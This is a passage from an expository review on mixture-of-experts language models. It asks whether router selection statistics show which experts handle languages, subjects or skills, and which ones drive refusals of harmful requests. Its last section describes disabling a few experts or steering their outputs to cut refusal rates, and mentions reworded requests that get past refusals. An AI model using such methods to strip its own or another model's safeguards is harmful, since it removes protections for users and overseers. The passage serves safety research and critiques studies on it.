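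*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer test in Llama-7B, another model without separate experts. Removing a single weight that creates a massive activation lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%, whereas removing 7,000 other very large weights left it at 69.2%. Restoring the lost activation brought accuracy back only to about 50%. The weight must therefore have other effects, and the same could be true of a Super Expert. A partial recovery in Qwen would be consistent with the expert having a specific function but would not show that it had one.

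Finally, adding an expert should help the target task more than it helps others. If only mathematics is tested, general support could also explain an improvement, such as the gains from raising experts' routing weights described earlier. Yu and colleagues found that making their super weight somewhat larger slightly raised average accuracy across tests. When Ali and colleagues pruned half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts by frequency, they removed one of its Super Experts. Keeping that expert instead raised average accuracy on nine tests by more than five percentage points.

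## Can routing show that an expert handles a subject, a language or a skill?

The claim that an expert "handles Arabic" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. It may mean participation, where the router selects the expert on some Arabic text, or preference, where the router selects it more often on Arabic than on other text. It may also mean that the expert is necessary, so that the model predicts Arabic worse without it, or that Arabic is its exclusive function, so that removing it worsens predictions on Arabic and little else. Counts of the router's selections can establish only participation and preference.

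### What an expert receives and what it promotes

Herbst and colleagues compared the tokens each OLMoE expert receives with the next tokens its output promotes. They ran the model on a million tokens and recorded which ones the router sent to each expert. To find the promoted tokens, they compared each expert's output with the vocabulary vectors. They also grouped similar tokens by sorting the vocabulary into k clusters, with k ranging from 10 to 5,000. With k at 5,000, one cluster contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

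They then measured how far an expert's distribution over clusters, P, departs from the average for its layer, Q. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. The score is 0 if the expert matches its layer and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. Suppose that 60% of the tokens an expert promotes come from a cluster that supplies only 1% of the tokens its layer promotes. If its other tokens follow the layer's proportions, the expert scores about 0.36.

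| Expert in OLMoE | Apparent role | Received, k = 10 | Received, k = 5,000 | Promoted, k = 10 | Promoted, k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing game terms | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

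LaTeX is a typesetting language in which formulas contain many nested brackets. Expert 17 receives variables, commands and punctuation in a mixture close to its layer's average, so a token count would make it look unspecialised. But its output strongly favours closing brackets. Expert 60, by contrast, receives distinctive fragments such as "iy" and "az" but promotes a more varied set of tokens.

The score for received tokens depends on the token and not on its context, so it can be low even when the subject affects routing. Expert 59 receives mostly common words such as "and" and "into", often in passages about games, but "and" counts the same in a rulebook as in a novel.

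Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks, because their scores for promoted tokens are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But the score is a divergence, and splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower it, so almost any expert would score higher with finer clusters. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence against broad subject experts, provided that those clusters correspond to subjects. The only example given is a cluster of word stems such as "analys" and "correl", and an expert devoted to biology might not score high with clusters like that.

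### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert, based on the passages where the expert contributed most and the tokens it promoted there. To test the labels, they picked ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers and had the language model write 20 test cases from each label. They checked all 600 cases by hand.

Each case has a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's logit. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. In 80% of the cases written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select the labelled expert.

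The top-eight result shows less than it seems to. OLMoE's router selects eight experts and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert that pushes towards the target is in the top eight. The 80% figure is also close to chance, since a random expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The useful finding is the contrast with the matched cases, where the router consistently selected the labelled expert. The labels predict when the router selects an expert, and the expert's output then usually favours the expected word.

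Herbst and colleagues describe this as causal evidence, but they tested it using attribution. They did not ablate, or remove, an expert to see whether "room" became less likely or whether other components would compensate. They close by advising readers to treat such labels as tentative and check them with ablations.

### Why similar labels score 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in another

In the tests by Herbst and colleagues, most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. When Lasy and colleagues produced labels with the same method, the labels scored only 0.38 on average for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Their own RouterInterp descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE.

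Much of the gap comes from the share of test passages on which the expert was active. Herbst and colleagues used ten active and ten inactive passages, and Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct "active" answers, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Always answering "active" therefore scores 20/30 = 0.67 on the first test and 30/115 = 0.26 on the second.

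The mix of active and inactive passages also affects the scores of judges who use the label well. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 80% of the active passages and 80% of the inactive ones. On the balanced test, the F1 score is 0.80. With 15 active passages and 85 inactive ones, the judge identifies 12 of the active passages, misses three and wrongly marks 17 inactive ones as active, so the score falls to 24/44 = 0.55, even though the label is equally informative in both tests.

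The tests also measure different things. Herbst and colleagues took their active passages from those where the expert contributed most and accepted a rough fit to the label. Lasy and colleagues used any passage containing a token that the router had sent to the expert and required that token to match the description in context. A label can therefore correctly describe an expert's largest contributions but miss most of the tokens the expert processes. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

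Herbst and colleagues found the same fault in some of their own labels. One label was that an expert predicts verbs of "achievement and overcoming" after words such as modal verbs. The expert was also active before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the label identified only one of the ten passages where the expert was active. The stricter test is the better guide to when the router selects an expert, but neither test measures whether the model needs that expert.

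### "Domain experts" and "driver experts"

*What Gets Activated* distinguishes domain experts, which the router favours for a particular kind of text, from driver experts, which strongly influence the model's predictions. The study examines Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE on emotion recognition in television dialogue, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and MMLU.

An expert's domain score is

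(1 − H) × A,

where A is its utilisation rate on the task and H is the average of −p log p, with p its routing weight among the selected experts. The H term is an entropy, meant to reward experts that the router selects with confidence. However, with natural logarithms −p log p never exceeds 0.37, so the first factor always lies between 0.63 and 1 and the score depends mostly on the utilisation rate. A very small weight also counts as confident: p = 0.02 gives 0.08, whereas p = 0.4 gives 0.37.

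This score, like that of Do and colleagues, doesn't compare tasks. Its definition also gives specialists high scores, but the paper's discussion treats unusually low scores as a sign of specialisation.

To find driver experts, the researchers shifted the router's scores by a vector of length one and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For example, if two selected experts have equal weights, adding 1 to one expert's score changes the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.73 and 0.27. This intervention measures how sensitive the predictions are to an expert's weight. It does not show whether the change improves the predictions or whether the expert matters more for mathematics than for other text.

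The researchers then multiplied the scores of each group of experts by a factor such as 0.8 to reduce the experts' weights, or 1.2 to raise them. The table shows accuracy after the reduction.

| Task | Model | Original | Domain experts reduced | Driver experts reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Mixtral | 51.4% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| | DeepSeekMoE-16B | 60.8% | 55.3% | 51.5% |
| | Qwen1.5-MoE | 61.3% | 54.2% | 50.3% |
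| Mathematics | Mixtral | 80.1% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| | DeepSeekMoE-16B | 84.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| | Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
| MMLU | Mixtral | 63.2% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| | DeepSeekMoE-16B | 47.6% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| | Qwen1.5-MoE | 60.1% | 59.0% | 59.1% |

Reducing the driver experts did more harm than reducing the domain experts in seven of the nine rows. The exceptions are DeepSeekMoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE on MMLU, and the difference for Qwen is tiny. According to the paper's text, Mixtral's accuracy on emotions fell to 43.1% with domain experts reduced and to 44.1% with driver experts reduced, which would be a third exception. But the two numbers are probably swapped, because they contradict both the paper's table and the general claim they are meant to illustrate.

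The researchers chose the driver experts because changes to their weights affect the output, so their advantage is expected. It is more interesting that reducing the domain experts also lowered accuracy in every row. But there is no comparison with random experts, or with equally active experts that scored highly on a different task, so the drop may not be specific to the domain experts.

Raising the weights improved all nine results, but these figures also have problems. On mathematics, raising the domain experts' weights gave exactly the same accuracy as raising the driver experts' weights in all three models (82.1%, 86.8% and 81.6%). The two groups can't be identical, because reducing their weights had different effects, so the matching figures may be a copying error. Also, multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it, so the intervention would sometimes have the opposite of its intended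 effect.

### Languages in early, middle and late layers

Languages are easier to study than subjects because translations can keep the content the same. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* uses translated sentences to study four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. It averages the router's probabilities over each sentence and compares that average with the one for the English version.

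In Qwen3, routing for all 12 languages tested differed from routing for English by a large amount in the first and last layers and a small amount in the middle ones. The other models showed the same general pattern, but OLMoE, which was trained on little non-English text, showed it clearly only for French and Chinese, and the first two layers of Phi-3.5-MoE didn't fit it.

The models also did better at reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between a language's routing difference from English and comprehension in that language ranged from −0.95 to −0.80. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.60 and −0.40. Similar routing may help the model use what it learned in English, but more training text in a language could also produce both the similar routing and the better comprehension.

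Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested whether Qwen3 needs the experts that its router reserves for a single language. They added up each expert's utilisation rates over the languages studied and called the expert exclusive to a language if that language's share of the total exceeded a threshold. They then blocked a language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers and gave the model school mathematics problems in that language.

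| Language | Intact | Early layers blocked | Middle layers blocked | Late layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| Japanese | 85.6% | 82.8% | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

The losses in Swahili and Bengali are strong evidence that the model needs the blocked experts for those languages. The losses are also selective. Blocking the early Swahili experts lowered accuracy in the other seven languages tested by only 1.6 points on average, and blocking the early Bengali experts lowered it by 2.7. This is partly because the researchers chose experts that the router seldom selects for other languages, so blocking them couldn't do much damage there.

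The number of exclusive experts a language had was a poor predictor of how much it depended on them. English and Chinese had the most per layer on average, but English accuracy hardly changed when the researchers blocked its exclusive experts. The model can presumably route English text to many other experts that have processed English. German and the other widely spoken European languages had few exclusive experts, so their small losses in accuracy may be due to the researchers blocking so few experts.

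The damage also doesn't show what the experts do. All the problems were mathematical, but the early Swahili experts are unlikely to be mathematics experts. In an example with Chinese, blocking early experts made the model misunderstand the question, whereas blocking late experts made it mix languages in its answer. Scoring only the final answer would have counted both as failures at mathematics.

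### Borrowing English experts

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* tried to improve the middle layers instead of damaging them. It identified experts that the router selects much more often on English mathematics than on general text, usually by more than 30 percentage points. This left 22 experts in Qwen3's 28 middle layers. It then raised these experts' scores while the model solved problems in other languages, either by half a standard deviation of the layer's scores or to the layer's maximum score. It did the same with experts for medicine.

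| Model | Mathematics, before → after | Medicine, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

These figures are averages over languages other than English, and individual languages varied much more. In gpt-oss-20b, mathematics in Swahili improved by 9.6 points but mathematics in Chinese fell by 2.8, and in Qwen3 mathematics in Thai fell by 4.4. English mathematics got slightly worse in all three models.

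Extending the intervention even slightly beyond the middle layers lowered accuracy substantially, as did random changes to the router. Suppressing experts never improved results, but it did little harm when applied to many language experts in the middle layers or to task experts in the early and late ones. Promoting language experts in the first and last layers at the same time tended to cancel the gains.

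The pattern suggests that the middle-layer experts can contribute to mathematics in several languages and that the router sometimes underuses them. Random changes did harm, so the choice of experts evidently mattered. But the gains are small, and the researchers chose the threshold and strength of the intervention separately for each model. With 250 mathematics problems per language, one percentage point is two or three problems, so some gains may come from the search over settings. The researchers also don't report whether the mathematics experts would have helped as much with medicine.

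The researchers found no expert that specialised in both a task and a language, and they take this as evidence that the model separates the two. But the groups are so small that a lack of overlap is weak evidence. If 100 of the 3,584 experts in Qwen3's middle layers were language experts, a random set of 22 would contain 0.6 of them on average. The high threshold also excludes any expert with a moderate preference for both.

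### Removing whole groups for languages and skills

In the test of Command A+ described earlier, Salomone and colleagues blocked sets of 16 experts that the router preferred for a given language or skill. For five of the six sets, this damaged that language or skill more than blocking random sets usually did. Routing preference was therefore a fair guide to which experts a language or skill needed, at least for whole sets. It was a poor guide to whether a set served only that language or skill, and only the Arabic set met this stricter standard. Blocking it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. English was the next most affected language, but its loss rose less than a quarter as much as the loss on Arabic.

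For the other sets, the result depended on the test. Blocking the Spanish set harmed mainly Spanish on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia text it also raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, a third of its effect on Spanish. Blocking the mathematics set raised the loss on correct mathematical solutions by 0.37 nats and on solutions in other areas by at most 0.08, which looks selective. But when the model had to solve problems itself, accuracy fell by 16 points on mathematics and by 11 on a general reasoning test. The mathematics test had only 25 questions, so its drop amounts to four problems, and the reasoning test had only 80.

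The strangest result came from programming, where blocking the code set raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats but did not change how many of 60 programs the model got right. The model seems to need these experts to predict the wording of programming problems well, but their role in solving the problems is unclear. With only one of these measures, researchers would have concluded that the code set was either essential or irrelevant, depending on which they used.

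Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates cleanly because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas mathematics and programming share reasoning steps. This is plausible, but their way of building the sets may also have hidden some separation. They say the Spanish and Arabic sets share experts 30 and 86, which suggests that each set consists of the same 16 expert numbers blocked in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next, so choosing experts separately for each layer might have given cleaner results.

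### Single experts and single concepts

The clearest effects of removing one expert come from a very unusual model. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the model gave "brain" a 15.6% probability of being the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Setting one layer-6 expert's output to zero reduced that probability to 3.9%. Rewriting the output vector of another expert, one associated with places, nearly halved the probability of place names on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

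The model is one of the small networks described earlier, which Ternovtsii and Bilak trained on Wikipedia text. Each of its experts is a single neuron and so has rank 1, meaning that it reads one direction in the hidden state and writes one direction back. It pushes the prediction the same way on every token, except that the size and sign of its output vary. An expert in Qwen3 has 768 neurons and can push in many directions.

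Even in this model, most experts don't have a clear subject. The researchers inspected the ten words that each expert's output most favoured, and judged only about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately mixed. The "brain" result also covers only one word after one prompt, and the researchers chose the expert because it had the largest routing weight in its layer for that prompt. A lower probability for "brain" is compatible with a higher one for "illness", so it doesn't show that the model lost medical knowledge.

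In Qwen3, a full-sized model, Athmaram and colleagues tested whether experts that receive words about a concept also promote that concept. They picked out the experts that the router most often ranked first for Chinese words about religion, and forced them on while the model continued neutral English prompts. English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as when they forced on random experts. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the experts were not merely repeating their usual input.

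The absolute effect was small, however. The probability of a religious word rose from about 0.1% to 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed.

Of the nine concepts that Athmaram and colleagues tested, only religion and money had strong effects, and law had a weak one. When they forced the model to use the experts that most often received words about nature, religious words became more likely and words about nature became less likely. Anyone who had labelled those experts by counting their tokens would have wrongly expected them to make words about nature more likely.

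### Which claims survive

Routing can show that an expert participates in processing a text, since the log records this directly. If the router never selects an expert on a text, setting that expert's output to zero cannot change the model's predictions on that text. A low but non-zero selection rate doesn't justify the same conclusion, as the Super Experts show.

Researchers can also show that the router favours an expert for Swahili or for LaTeX if they compare the expert's rate on that kind of text with its rate on others, and if the result holds on a different collection. As the LaTeX and nature examples show, this doesn't establish what the expert contributes.

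Showing that a model needs particular experts for a language, subject or skill requires an intervention, such as blocking those experts. Blocking the early experts for Swahili and Bengali did severe and selective damage, as did blocking the Arabic set in Command A+. Routing preferences helped researchers find these groups, but the routing preferences of the English experts were also strong, and blocking those experts left English unharmed. In ordinary large models, there is little comparable evidence that a language, subject or skill depends on a single expert.

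The claim that an expert handles only one subject, language or skill has the least support. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often processes Spanish may also do many other things, and that Spanish may be only a small part of what it processes across a broader range of text. Similarly, when a pruned model still writes good code with half its experts, the remaining experts are sufficient for code but may also serve other purposes.

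The different uses of an expert may also involve different neurons, as described earlier. Zhou and colleagues checked whether routing alone could explain the differences between subjects. If it did, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order of importance on every subject, but the most important ones overlapped less between subjects than this would predict.

Even the Arabic result only partly shows exclusivity. It concerns 16 experts acting together, and Salomone and colleagues compared the damage to Arabic with the damage to a few other languages. To show that those experts handle only Arabic, they would also have to rule out damage to all the model's other abilities, including using tools and following long instructions, which they did not test.

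## Can routing show which experts produce refusals or reveal harmful requests?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some researchers call the experts that a router favours on such requests "safety experts". This label combines two claims. The first is that routing is associated with whether a request is harmful. The second is that particular experts cause the refusal, which is a claim about the effect of intervening on them. The first claim could be true even if no expert had a special role in refusing.

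### Detecting harmful requests from expert loads

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a regulator to check a cloud service for harmful requests without reading what users wrote. The system counts the threads, or parallel strands of work, that the graphics processor starts for each expert while the model processes the prompt. In OLMoE, this number rose linearly with the number of tokens the expert received, so it is a good substitute for a count of the router's selections.

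A linear classifier gave each request a risk score. Its inputs were each expert's share of its layer's load and four summary figures per layer, such as the share of experts that received any tokens, for a total of 1,088 numbers in OLMoE. The classifier multiplied each number by a learned weight and added up the results.

They took harmful requests from several public test collections, and in each run they trained the classifier without one collection and then tested it on that collection. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.9985 across four models, two types of graphics processor and four held-out collections. With a fixed cut-off, the classifier labelled 85% to 98% of requests correctly.

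About half the requests in these tests were harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, and the classifier flagged 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, then out of 100,000 requests it would flag 90 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be harmful, so a regulator could not rely on routing alone, even though it does help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

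### Harm, topic or wording

Lv and colleagues made the harmless requests in these tests by replacing the harmful words in the harmful requests and keeping the phrasing, so a question about how to poison a dog might become one about how to feed a dog. The classifier therefore couldn't succeed by recognizing the typical style of test collections of harmful requests. Each pair still differs in vocabulary, and often in topic, although Lv and colleagues say that harmful intent is the only difference.

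Routing closely reflects vocabulary. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, identified 91.2% of the tokens in short texts from the expert selections alone. *ROUTESCAN* adds up the loads over a whole prompt, which loses word order and much other detail. When Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct medical prompts from these totals, they recovered none of the exact names, dates or conditions. They could still tell better than chance whether a prompt concerned cancer (AUROC 0.746, on scenarios left out of training).

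Research on models without separate experts gives another reason to suspect that routing differences reflect the wording of prompts rather than their harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states to recognise malicious prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the collections used for training, but it was also mostly above 95% for a classifier that only counted words and short phrases. On two other collections of malicious prompts, the hidden-state classifiers recognised at most 43%, and in some cases almost none.

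Wang, Wei and colleagues then rewrote malicious prompts to make the content harmless while keeping the phrasing, much as Lv and colleagues did. The classifiers wrongly labelled most of the rewritten prompts as malicious. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

*ROUTESCAN*'s classifier could not rely on phrasing in this way, because its training data contained both versions of each prompt. This may be why it did so much better on new collections. It could still be relying on alarming words. Testing it on harmless questions that contain such words would help check this, as would training a word-count classifier on the same pairs, but Lv and colleagues report neither test.

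They also tested harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.954 and 1, even for types of rewording absent from training. However, the harmless requests in this test were not reworded, so the classifier may have recognised the rewording instead of the harm.

### Router scores and hidden states

Words alone are a less likely explanation when the harm depends on a picture. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied two mixture-of-experts models that accept images, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. They used HoliSafe, a benchmark with separate safety labels for the image, the question and the combination. For example, a request for a funny caption and a photograph of a disabled parking space are each harmless, but the benchmark labels the combination unsafe.

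The researchers recorded the router's score for every expert in every layer at the last token of the prompt, which gives 6,144 scores in Qwen3-VL. They trained a linear classifier on these scores from about 5,000 labelled requests and returned a fixed refusal whenever it classified a request as unsafe. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the final layer's hidden state. The table gives Qwen3-VL's error rates, where an error is a refusal in the first row and an unsafe answer in the next four.

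| Type of request | Model alone | With router-score classifier | With hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything safe | 3.0% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Unsafe only in combination | 50.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe question, safe image | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe question, unsafe image | 84.5% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Both unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 33.6% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

In Kimi-VL, the average error fell from 67.8% to 5.4%. On both models, the router-score classifier also did much better than safety instructions or further training of the model.

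The similar results for hidden states follow from the router being a linear map. If a classifier multiplies the router's scores, Px (its matrix times the hidden state), by weights w, then

w · (Px) = (Pᵀw) · x,

which is itself a linear classifier on the hidden state. A layer's router scores can't contain anything about a request that its hidden state lacks. The classifier's success shows that the models' hidden states separate most safe requests from unsafe ones, but it says nothing about what the selected experts then do. (The small advantage over the hidden-state classifier may come from using every layer instead of only the last.)

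Information about whether a request is harmful is evidently spread across the router's scores, as one would expect if each score is a different reading of the same hidden state. If a few experts specialised in harmful content, their scores should be far more useful than the rest. Yang and colleagues tested the system with only eight of the 128 scores in each layer of Qwen3-VL. With the eight that had the largest weights, it refused 8.5% of safe requests and answered 12.5% of requests with an unsafe image. With eight random experts per layer, it refused 10.7% and answered 17.0%. With 64 per layer, random experts did about as well as selected ones.

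The classifier also learned to recognize specific kinds of unsafe request more than harm in general. When the researchers trained it without requests in which only the image was unsafe, the system answered 83.4% of such requests, about as many as the model alone. Leaving out requests whose parts are unsafe only in combination raised the error rate on those requests from 2% to 32%.

The system gave no unsafe answers on two other benchmarks, but Yang and colleagues report only its performance on their unsafe requests. A classifier that flagged anything unfamiliar would also score perfectly. Kimi-VL's accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with images, fell from 43% to 37% with the classifier in place, which suggests that it blocked some harmless questions.

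### Twelve experts and 22 percentage points

The best-known evidence that particular experts produce refusals comes from Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*. They used counts of the router's selections to pick out small groups of experts, disabled them, and measured how often the models still refused harmful requests. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts lowered the refusal rate from 93.6% to 71.6%. That is a drop of 22 percentage points, or 23.5% of the original rate, though the paper calls it a 22% drop. In three other models, disabling between two and five experts lowered the refusal rate by about 20 to 22 points.

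These are large effects for so few experts, although more than two thirds of the refusals remained in every model. Controls are needed to tell whether the experts are specifically responsible for refusing, and Lai and colleagues ran two. One tested a separate group of experts that they believe identify harmful content. Classifiers trained on those experts' outputs distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than classifiers trained on the outputs of random experts nearby. This is evidence about detection, not refusal. The result may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the group, because heavily used experts process more of each prompt and so give a classifier more information.

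The other control removed the step that keeps only experts that rank highly in repeated samples of the prompts. Without that step, the method selected 15 experts instead of 12, and disabling those lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points, to 86.6%. So the loss of refusals after disabling the original 12 depended on which experts were chosen, not just on disabling a dozen or so heavily used ones.

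The preprint version of the study doesn't report the effect of disabling random experts or check whether the models still worked normally. Disabling random experts would probably have made little difference, as in the Super Expert study, so a better control would be to disable experts as active as the ones it disabled. Checking that the models still worked matters because a garbled reply doesn't count as a refusal, so a broken model could appear to refuse less.

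Lai and colleagues also define both groups without using harmless prompts, so an expert that the router uses heavily on all text could qualify as an identifier of harmful content. This is a realistic worry because they report that routing on harmless prompts resembled routing on ordinary harmful ones.

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, supply some of the missing controls. They disabled sets of experts in five models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, and sorted the replies to 100 harmful prompts by hand. None of the replies were garbled. They compared random sets with two kinds of selected set, one based on how much more often the router selects an expert on harmful prompts, and the other on an attribution score. The sets chosen by attribution mattered more to refusals than those chosen by counts in 24 of 25 comparisons, and more than the average random set in all 25.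 (The comparisons are not independent, because each model supplied five overlapping sets.)

Disabling the experts chosen by counts did not always reduce refusals much more than disabling random sets. In one comparison, DeepSeek's unmodified 16-billion-parameter model refused 82 of the 100 prompts. Disabling the experts chosen by counts removed eight of those refusals, while disabling random sets removed about five on average. In OLMoE, disabling the experts chosen by counts made refusals more common.

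In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling the ten experts with the highest counts removed only four of 94 refusals, and this was the one comparison in which counts beat attribution. In *SAFEx*, by contrast, 12 experts in the same model accounted for 22 points. The two studies used different prompts and selection rules, so the later result doesn't refute *SAFEx*, but it does show that a router can favour experts on harmful prompts even when the model can refuse without them.

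A small study of Mixtral suggests the same. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, classed 216 of the model's 256 experts as shared between harmful and harmless prompts. Disabling five experts that the router favoured on harmless prompts also reduced refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100, which is hard to explain if refusals come from the experts favoured on harmful prompts. But the unmodified model refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in another, a difference as large as the reduction from disabling those experts.

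### Does a routing difference predict an effect on refusals?

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested directly whether routing identifies the experts that matter for refusal. They derived steering vectors from each expert's outputs, added them to the model's hidden states while it ran, and measured how these changed the model's tendency to refuse. They then checked whether the experts with the most effective vectors were also those the router treated differently on harmful prompts.

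Their measure of routing was

dₑ = fₑ(harmful) − fₑ(harmless),

where fₑ is the share of tokens for which expert e is the router's first choice in its layer. They computed it from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using the last five tokens of each. The table gives the rank correlation between dₑ and a score for how likely the model was to refuse after steering. Each model ran with three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message.

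| Model | No system prompt | Short safety instruction | Longer safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.21 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Mixtral | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OLMoE | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.35 |

The nine correlations between dₑ and refusal score average 0.06, and six of them are positive. They would be clearly negative if the experts favoured on harmful prompts had the most effective vectors.

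In a second test, Marbut and colleagues compared vectors from experts with large routing differences with vectors from random experts below the threshold. The first group was more effective in gpt-oss-20b under all three system prompts (p ≤ 0.02). In Mixtral and OLMoE, it was not significantly better under any prompt, and in Mixtral with safety instructions, the vectors from random experts did better on average. Each measurement used only 25 harmful prompts and the first 25 tokens of the reply, so the test could easily have missed small differences.

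The two tests seem to disagree about gpt-oss-20b. The correlations in the first were weak and inconsistent, but routing helped in the second. This may be because the second test counted large differences in either direction, whereas ranking by dₑ puts experts that the router strongly favours on harmless prompts at the opposite end from those it favours on harmful ones. If both kinds of expert have effective vectors, a rank correlation can be close to zero even though large differences are informative. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence against routing than the comparison with random experts is.

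### Why first choices looked so concentrated

In gpt-oss-20b, these routing differences are large for a handful of experts and almost zero for hundreds. A model with a few safety experts would show this pattern, but much of the concentration here comes from counting only the router's first choice for each token. The router selects four of the layer's 32 experts per token. On average, those four held 15% of the total routing probability, hardly more than the 12.5% they would hold if all 32 were equally probable. The first choice had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

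With weights this close, a tiny change can reverse the order of two experts while leaving the layer's output almost the same. Suppose the router selects experts A, B, C and D on every prompt. On harmful prompts it gives A 3.9% of the probability and B 3.8%, and on harmless prompts it gives A 3.8% and B 3.9%. If only first choices count, A is counted on 100% of harmful prompts and 0% of harmless ones, the largest difference possible. If all four selections count, A is counted on 100% of both, and the difference is zero.

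When Marbut and colleagues counted all four selections instead of only the first, the entropy of the routing differences in gpt-oss-20b rose by 38%, which means the differences were less concentrated in a few experts. The entropy was still lower than in the other two models. First-choice counts therefore exaggerated the concentration but may not have created all of it. That would fit with gpt-oss-20b being the only model where routing beat random choice.

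### Detection and refusal may involve different experts

Marbut and colleagues offer a possible defence of safety experts, based on the distinction in *SAFEx* between experts that identify harmful content and experts that control the response. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts may find the first kind, while steering works best with the second. This is more plausible because they measured routing at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its refusal, and routing during a prompt only partly predicts routing during the answer.

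Researchers can look for experts linked to refusal by comparing how a model routes harmful requests that it refuses and harmful requests that it answers. Since both groups are harmful, a difference in routing is more likely to be related to the refusal. Yang and colleagues chose experts mainly in this way and raised their router scores, hoping to make the models safer. At the higher of two strengths, Qwen3-VL's average error on HoliSafe fell only from 33.6% to 32.1%, and Kimi-VL's hardly changed. But on one of the other benchmarks, Qwen3-VL's unsafe answers fell from 57% to 42.5%. So these experts had some influence on refusals, but far less than one might expect from the classifier's accuracy.

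The experts that Yang and colleagues chose for steering were also not the ones with the largest weights in their classifier, and the correlation was close to zero in both models. This is consistent with detection and control depending on different experts, but classifier weights are a poor measure of importance here. When many scores carry the same information, training can give one expert a large weight and another a small one even if either expert's score would work equally well.

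Steering tests whether a vector derived from an expert can change refusals, while ablation tests whether the model needs the expert in order to refuse. Marbut and colleagues computed each expert's output even on tokens that the router would not have sent to it, so an expert that the model almost never uses on harmful requests could still supply an effective vector. The model might also need an expert whose vector is ineffective. The weak correlations are evidence against using routing to predict steering, but they don't contradict the losses that Lai and colleagues found when they disabled experts.

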